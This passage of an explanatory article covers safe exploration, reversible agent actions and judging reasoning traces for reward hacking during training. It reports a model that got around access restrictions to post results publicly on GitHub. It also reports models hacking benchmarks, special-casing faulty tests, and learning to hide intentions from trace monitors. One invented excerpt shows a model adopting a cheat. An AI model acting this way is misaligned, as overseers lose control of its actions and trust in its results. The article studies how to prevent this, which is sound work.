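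Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm applies a stricter condition that it can check efficiently. This condition may exclude some safe policies. If the level *δ* is below 100%, risk also accumulates over repeated outings. With *δ* at 99% and 100 independent outings, the chance of returning from all of them may be as low as 37%.

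*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that an agent can't permanently stop trying any course of action if it must eventually behave optimally in every computable environment. If it gave one up, there would be another environment, identical up to that point, where one more attempt would have brought the highest possible reward forever.

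The gambler in the bandit problem had to keep trying worse machines for a similar reason, but each trial cost at most a payout. Here, something the agent keeps trying may destroy it. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent will be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it can no longer cause its own destruction. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever.

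An agent can avoid this result by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that weighs risks by its prior beliefs may reasonably decide to stop exploring. It then relies on those beliefs to decide which actions to leave untried.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that an agent that explores at random must visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. To avoid such dangerous experiments, the agent needs prior knowledge from another source. A teacher's demonstrations can supply some of this knowledge. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. The mentor must reliably avoid disasters but need not be especially good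 at the task.

More accurate knowledge helps, but the agent also needs a suitable limit on risk. In a grid-world experiment in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent with a highly accurate prior and a strict risk limit almost never entered unsafe states, and it learned faster than any other version. With a looser limit, it behaved less safely than an agent with a less accurate prior, because it correctly judged that moving closer to danger carried little risk and did so.

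### Simulators, undo and approval

When an agent doesn't know which actions are safe, its designers can limit the harm a failed attempt does. A simulator lets a driving program crash without hurting anyone, though it can only reveal dangers it reproduces. On a real system, designers can make actions reversible or require approval before the agent acts.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate an agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's effects on the world. They sort actions into four classes:

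| Class | Example | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Reading a file | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Delete it |
| Compensable | Sending an email | Send a correction |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | No adequate repair |

They argue that the costs of the last two classes are properties of the actions, so a better planner can't reduce them. This applies only once the agent has acted, since a better planner may still avoid the action or postpone it until the agent knows more.

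*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to tree search on websites. Submitting a form or deleting an item can permanently alter a site, but earlier methods assumed that an agent could always return to a previous page and find it unchanged. WebOperator tries reversible actions early and defers destructive ones. To backtrack, it repeats the necessary steps in a parallel browser tab and changes the main tab only after checking that each page matches its record.

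It also has to recognise destructive actions. Before a click, it uses simple rules, such as treating most buttons as risky and most links as safe. After the click, it inspects the network traffic for requests that usually change data on the server. If it finds one, it discards all earlier states and starts a new search tree from the current page. This keeps the search consistent but doesn't undo the change.

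An agent's effects outside its own system are harder to undo than those inside it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that the ability to undo outside effects is rarer than the ability to undo changes to memory or to a partly completed task. A saved copy may not be enough. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the agent's authority to restore it, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Restoring an old file can also erase a colleague's later work.

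Waghmare and Sufi therefore base approval on both whether the agent has permission to use the tool and whether the action can be undone. Their system can ask for approval before an agent that has read data sends anything out. They replayed recorded runs that included 29 successful attacks traceable to a particular action. The system would have asked for approval before all 29, compared with 18 under a simple rule that separates reading from writing. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have made 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the simple rule.

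The comparison is less decisive than it looks. All 11 additional catches depended on treating web page requests as a possible way for data to leak. The ratings are also uncertain. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample of tools with AI assistance, and only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the system's. Nobody approved or refused anything in the replay, so it doesn't show how much harm the system would prevent.

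### Different rules for thoughts and acts

Suppose an act succeeds with probability *q*, success is worth 1, and failure causes a loss of *C*. Acting is worthwhile on average only if *C* is below *q*/(1 − *q*). The same limit applies to *λ* in the penalty model, but a trainer chooses *λ*, while *C* is real damage. Giving up on a hard problem was an unwelcome response to a penalty on failed reasoning, but it is the right response when a failed act would do too much damage.

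When a plan's probability of success, *q*, is 0.99, acting is worthwhile if failure would do less than 99 times as much harm as success would do good. If the agent first tests its plans in a simulation that catches nine in ten of the failures and passes every success, the limit rises to 990 times. The simulation works by letting plans fail where they do no damage, so penalising every simulated failure could make the agent's real actions riskier.

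One case shows why a rule about actions must apply before their results are known. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model in internal testing was told to post its results only to Slack. The model got around restrictions on outside access and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

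The consequences seem to have been mild, but OpenAI couldn't make the information private again. If the model had considered a public post in its reasoning and then dropped the idea, the information would have stayed inside the company. Whether the idea's aim is acceptable is a separate question from how much harm trying it could do. A penalty in later training couldn't have undone the post, so the check had to work before the model posted anything.

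## How can training tell a reasonable failed branch from an illegitimate strategy?

The most reliable sign of an illegitimate strategy is that its answer stops working once someone fixes the weakness it exploits. Judging an abandoned branch from its text is much harder, because a reasonable attempt that failed and a discarded plan to cheat can both come before the same correct answer.

An illegitimate strategy is a line of reasoning that aims at something the task doesn't permit, such as satisfying the grader without doing the task. When a model earns reward this way, researchers call it reward hacking. A branch can be wasteful, unlucky or badly executed without being illegitimate.

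### Four tests for a branch

1. Does the branch aim at the task or at the grader?
2. Does the model entertain the claim or assert it?
3. Was the branch promising, given what the model knew at the time?
4. Did the model drop the branch for a good reason?

A branch can be illegitimate because it aims at the grader rather than the task. If a branch was just unpromising, or the model dropped it for a bad reason, the model only searched poorly.

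*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives a practical way to test whether a model's finished answer came from solving the task or exploiting a loophole. The researchers trained models on tasks with a known loophole, such as a hint in the prompt that gave the answer. They counted a response as a hack if it earned the reward with the loophole in place but not after they removed it. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to copy the hint, and it failed when they removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one.

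Six invented excerpts show how the tests apply to reasoning:

- **Prime numbers.** The task is to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. "Suppose there are only finitely many. Multiply them together, multiply by 4 and add 1. None of them divides the result. But it could be a product of other primes, as 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 = 3 × 7 is. So there's no contradiction. Try another construction."
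- **A guess.** The task is to find a positive whole number *n* for which *n*² − *n* = 132. "Try 11. 121 − 11 = 110, which is too small. Try 12."
- **Game of 24.** The numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. "13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. 4 × 4 + 10 = 26. That doesn't work, so drop 13 − 9."
- **Empty list.** The task is to write a function that averages a list of numbers. "I was going to raise an error for an empty list. The instructions don't cover that case, but one of the tests expects 0, so I'll return 0."
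- **Rejected cheat.** The task is to write a function that identifies leap years. "One test expects 1900 to be a leap year. I could make an exception for 1900 and pass. But 1900 wasn't a leap year, so I'll write the correct rule and point out the faulty test."
- **Adopted cheat.** The task is the same. "One test expects 1900 to be a leap year, which is wrong. I'll make an exception for 1900 so that every test passes."

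| Excerpt | Aim | Entertained or asserted? | Promising at the time? | Dropped for a good reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | Task | Entertained | Yes | Yes |
| A guess | Task | Entertained | Yes | Yes |
| Game of 24 | Task | Entertained | Yes | No |
| Empty list | Task, as the tests define it | Entertained | Yes | Yes |
| Rejected cheat | Grader, then task | Entertained | Only for passing the tests | Yes |
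| Adopted cheat | Grader | Acted on | Only for passing the tests | Not dropped |

The prime-number attempt was promising because a similar construction, with 1 subtracted instead of added, works for primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In the Game of 24, the model gave up after one continuation and missed (10 − 4) × 4 = 24, which was a search mistake rather than an attempt to cheat.

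### Where the tests conflict

The prime-number proof assumes something false, so a judge that checked every sentence for truth would penalise it. Li and colleagues, who compared the effects of different reasoning failures in *ARBOR*, avoid this by labelling what each step does. Their method has one label for introducing a hypothesis and another for deriving a result. It checks whether derived results follow from what the model has established, but it doesn't require a hypothesis to be true.

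In the leap-year task, the test of promise conflicts with the test of aim if "promising" means likely to earn reward, because the exception for 1900 is then the most promising move. So a judge has to ask whether a branch was a promising way to do the task.

A model can also reject a cheat for a bad reason. Suppose it had written, "The grader would probably notice an exception for 1900, so I'll use the correct rule." The code would be the same, but the model might cheat when it expected nobody to check. Penalising the sentence could teach the model to stop writing down its reason without changing it.

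The loophole test doesn't distinguish the empty-list excerpt from the leap-year cheat. The empty-list function would fail if someone changed the code's test to expect an error, just as the leap-year cheat would fail if someone corrected the test for 1900. But the instructions didn't specify how to handle an empty list, so the existing test was reasonable evidence of what the user wanted. To tell these cases apart, the judge needs to know what the task permits, which may not be in the trace.

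A model may also state a rule without following it. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents had to train other models to do better on benchmarks. Claude agents noted that they were not allowed to train on the benchmark's test data, and GPT agents wrote similar reminders. The agents mostly followed the rule, but despite this general awareness, GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly hacked the BFCL benchmark. In the 10-hour version of the task, which included 12 runs on BFCL, it did so with three of the four models it had to train.

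### Scoring answers and actions

An outcome reward doesn't penalize the failed prime-number construction if the proof eventually succeeds. But if the grader includes the faulty leap-year test, the reward goes to the cheat rather than the correct function.

A developer can add a penalty for final answers or actions that cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test bed for reward hacking, subtracted a fixed 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 whenever it detected a hack. Increasing the penalty reduced the hacking rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another. The penalties also allowed performance on the real task to keep improving.

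That last result matters because a model can stop hacking by becoming worse at everything. *Steering RL Training*, which compares several ways to reduce hacking, therefore uses two standards. A model trained with a loophole should hack no more than one trained without it, and should perform at least as well.

Penalties on answers and actions don't punish reasonable failed branches, but they require a way to detect illegitimate strategies. The methods in *Countdown-Code* all needed some access to the true reward or to whether the model had hacked. A developer who doesn't know about the faulty leap-year test can't penalise a model for exploiting it. A penalty also can't undo an irreversible action.

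### Rewards for progress

Developers can also reward a step for bringing the model closer to a correct answer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a process reward should measure this progress rather than the step's correctness. They point out that a model may need simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer.

They measure progress with a second model or procedure, called a prover, which tries to finish the answer. For a step *a* taken from an unfinished answer *s*, the progress is

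$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s),$$

where *V*<sup>*μ*</sup> is the prover's chance of success before the step and *Q*<sup>*μ*</sup> is its chance afterwards. The effective reward for the step is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

Here *Q*<sup>*π*</sup> is the chance that the model in training will succeed after the step, and *α* sets the weight on progress.

Ranking steps by how much they change the chance of success can give a different order from ranking them by the resulting chance. Suppose one step takes an unfinished answer from a 60% chance of success to 55%, and another takes a different answer from 20% to 40%. A search that selects for the higher chance keeps the first answer, although the latest step made it worse. A progress reward is higher for the second step because it improved the answer's chance.

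The prover has to differ from the model being trained. Standard reinforcement learning already compares the model's chances of success before and after each step, so measuring progress with the same model adds nothing to the outcome reward. But the prover can't be too strong, because it would then succeed after almost any step.

Suppose a step raises the model's own chance of success from 10% to 30%. One way to make a stronger prover is to give the model several attempts and keep a correct answer if there is one. If the attempts are independent and the check is perfect, the prover's chances are:

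| Attempts | Before the step | After the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 4 | 34% | 76% | 42 points |
| 32 | 97% | Almost 100% | 3 points |

In one search experiment, Setlur and colleagues found that a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. When they rewarded a model according to a strong prover's chance of success, the model learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could still solve the problem after a rephrasing, so the useless step earned a high reward.

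With suitable provers, progress rewards improved the accuracy of two Gemma models on competition mathematics by about 7% more than outcome rewards did. Models trained with progress rewards needed about a sixth as many training samples to reach the same accuracy, and they kept their advantage when allowed up to 128 attempts per problem. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to better exploration, because progress rewards reinforce useful steps even in traces that end in a wrong answer.

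A progress reward can also penalize a reasonable dead end only slightly, because a wrong turn barely reduces the chance of success for a prover that can backtrack. But the reward depends on what counts as success. In the leap-year task, correct code fails the faulty test, so the prover's chance of passing may be low until the model decides to make an exception for 1900. That decision makes a pass almost certain and earns a large reward. Setlur and colleagues compared final answers with known solutions, which leaves less room for this kind of cheating.

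### Labels for single steps

Yang, He and colleagues tested their verifier, whose training labels credit recovery from errors, and several others on the individual steps of 800 solutions:

| Verifier | Share of right steps it accepted | Share of accepted steps that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 97% | 63% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 38% | 86% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 35% | 94% |
| Yang, He and colleagues' verifier | 81% | 85% |

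A process reward based on Skywork's verdicts would penalise about two-thirds of the correct steps. The new verifier is better balanced, but it still rejects about one correct step in five. Its training labels also record only whether a step is correct, not its aim. For example, a model could reason without error about how to pass a test by writing code that makes an exception for 1900.

Judging steps in hindsight is another problem. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* instructs its judge to mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to correct a flaw in it, and counts a "misleading direction" as a flaw. Under this rule, a judge could penalise both the guess of 11 and the first prime-number construction, although the model had no better information when it tried them.

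The verifier in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) separates two judgments that most step labels combine. It first estimates whether a step contains an error, then uses that estimate to judge how well the step advances the solution. It could therefore show that the prime-number construction contains no error but doesn't lead to a proof. A developer could use the first judgment to discourage faulty steps without penalising every dead end.

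Rewarding steps also doesn't guarantee that they fit together. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Models trained only on process rewards often contradicted themselves, while those trained only on outcome rewards made errors in derivation and arithmetic. When outcomes made up a tenth of the reward, a measure of trace validity rose from 0.22 to 0.60.

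A more cautious option is to mask failed steps, which excludes them from the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce). This avoids penalising an honest attempt, but it can remove useful practice, as it did in the logic-proof experiment described earlier. The developer also has to identify the failed steps first.

A judge model could apply all four tests if the developer gave it written rules and a description of what the task permits. But adding its verdict to the reward would also train the model to get favorable verdicts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that the combined score of a verifier, a reward model and a monitor is still an imperfect reward, and that training will exploit its errors.

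| Training target | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | Rewards a cheat that the grader accepts, and reinforces everything in a successful trace |
| Penalties on answers and actions | Miss cheats that the detector doesn't recognise |
| Progress rewards | Credit a cheat if it makes the measured success more likely |
| Labels that credit recovery | Assess correctness but not aim, and can misjudge right steps |
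| Failed steps excluded from the loss | Give the model less practice at exploring |
| Written rules applied by a judge | Penalise some honest branches, and give the model a judge to exploit |

### More cheating after training on clean answers

Even correct labels on every outcome may not be enough. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) found that training a model only on honest solutions increased its reward hacking.

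GPT-4o-mini received simple programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to add a special case for the wrong one. It was instructed to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it added one 28% of the time.

The researchers then built a training set with no hacks:

1. They generated ten solutions for each problem and selected honest ones.
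2. They used a language model to identify any remaining hacks and removed them.
3. They checked the data by hand and removed two or three more that the language model had missed.

This left 146 examples, each with a reasoning trace and an honest solution. They trained one copy of the model with the original instructions and another without the encouragement to hack, then tested both on new problems of the same kind.

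The copy trained with the original instructions hacked less than before, as expected after training on honest solutions. The copy trained without the encouragement hacked significantly more than the untrained model, and nearly as much as a model trained entirely on hacks with the original instructions. One reader objected that this last comparison is misleading, because keeping the instructions may teach the model to hack only when told to.

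A likely explanation is in the reasoning traces. Half of them mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as wrong. Training on these traces without the instructions that had prompted this reasoning may have taught the model to think about the tests unprompted. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training may need to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes.

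The same 146 examples had different effects on other models. Training without the encouragement increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. For those two models, the examples' honest endings may have mattered more than their further thoughts about the tests. Every model still hacked more after this training than after training on the same examples with the original instructions.

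The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of considering a cheat and rejecting it. In one published trace, the model plans to return the first of three numbers to satisfy a faulty test, then writes a function that correctly returns the largest, without explaining the change. In another, the model writes that it could work around the incorrect test if necessary but will write the correct logic first. Neither trace contains a clear refusal like the one in the invented leap-year excerpt, and the researchers don't report how often such refusals occurred.

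They also used supervised training on examples from an unusual prompt, rather than reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. They tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They think the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They had not trained a model on the solutions without the reasoning traces, which would show more directly whether the traces were responsible.

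So there is some evidence for paying attention to the reasoning that training reinforces, but not for penalising every mention of a cheat. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that too much training against a monitor of the trace can teach a model to hide its intentions. Azarbal and colleagues say their results could be a reason to train against a monitor for suspicious intentions, but they also call this "the forbidden technique".

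Developers can use this evidence without scoring traces during reinforcement learning. They can avoid generating training data with prompts that encourage cheating, or keep the original prompt when they train on that data. *Countdown-Code* removed all traces that ended in hacks from the data for an initial round of training, and hacking stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. Azarbal and colleagues' result may differ because they used instructions that encouraged hacking, which affected even the traces that ended honestly.

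### A judge with 495 false alarms

Suppose a judge reviews 10,000 failed branches, of which 1% are illegitimate. It catches 95% of the illegitimate branches and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

If every flag leads to a penalty, the model receives 590 penalties, and 495 of them (84%) are for honest attempts. Most are false alarms because honest branches outnumber illegitimate ones by 99 to 1. For at least half of the penalties to be deserved, the judge would have to flag fewer than 1% of honest branches while still catching 95% of illegitimate ones.

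The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the share of illegitimate branches. If that share were 10%, the same judge would flag 950 illegitimate branches and 450 legitimate ones, so about two-thirds of the penalties would be deserved.

False alarms could also discourage the model from trying hard problems. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a flag subtracts 1, a 5% chance of a false alarm gives each honest failure an average penalty of 0.05. In the earlier penalty model, a penalty of that size was enough to make giving up better than trying when each try had a 1% chance of success.

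The errors would also be systematic. A judge is more likely to misread a false assumption in a proof, or a cheat that the model mentions only to reject, than a wrong guess at a number. The model would then learn to avoid those kinds of honest reasoning. Asking a second judge to confirm each flag would help only insofar as the two judges make different mistakes.

### How well can verifiers judge a single step?

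Current methods can be much less accurate than the judge in this example, even when they only have to find faulty reasoning. Li and colleagues had four expert annotators check the steps that several methods flagged in Qwen3-8B's traces. The figures for *ARBOR* and three other methods were:

| Method | Failure it looked for | Flags that the experts confirmed | Confirmed failures that it found |
|---|---|---|---|
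| Process verifier | Unsupported deduction | 9% | 9% |
| Token confidence | Unsupported deduction | 11% | 11% |
| *ARBOR* | Unsupported deduction | 78% | 80% |
| Words that signal a change of approach | Branch abandoned too soon | 27% | 62% |
| *ARBOR* | Branch abandoned too soon | 32% | 71% |

The last column counts only failures that at least one method flagged and the experts confirmed, so it may leave out failures that every method missed.

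In one logic puzzle, the process verifier missed a step that contradicted the model's assumption, then flagged a later step that correctly withdrew it. A penalty based on these verdicts would have punished the model for correcting its mistake.

Words such as "alternatively" are also a poor guide to whether a branch was given up too soon. Half of the steps they flagged abandoned a branch that could no longer succeed, so penalising these words would suppress justified backtracking as often as premature switching.

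The verifier in this comparison was built for mathematics, but the tasks were puzzles and planning. Li and colleagues also set its threshold so that it flagged the same share of text as their own method, and another threshold would give different figures. *ARBOR* did much better on unsupported deductions because it keeps track of what the model has already established, and a program can check whether a solution is still reachable. Li and colleagues say open-ended reasoning and mathematical proofs are outside *ARBOR*'s scope.

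Detailed human or model labels can help, but they are expensive to collect. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested verifiers on finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Its method did better than an ordinary verifier trained in the same setup, but a verifier with much more step-by-step supervision did best overall. A verifier trained on automatically inferred step labels did very badly.

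None of these tests measured whether a verifier can recognise an illegitimate aim. Doing so may be easier when a model's output contains an explicit plan to make an exception for a faulty test than when the wording could describe either an honest attempt or a cheat.

A judge that is too inaccurate to set penalties can still help people find problems. In the example with 10,000 failed branches, a reviewer who read only the 590 flagged ones would see 95 of the 100 illegitimate branches. The 495 false alarms would take the reviewer's time, but they wouldn't train the model to avoid honest attempts. The reviewer could check whether any of the 95 led to a dishonest answer or action, and fix the test or instruction that had made cheating possible.
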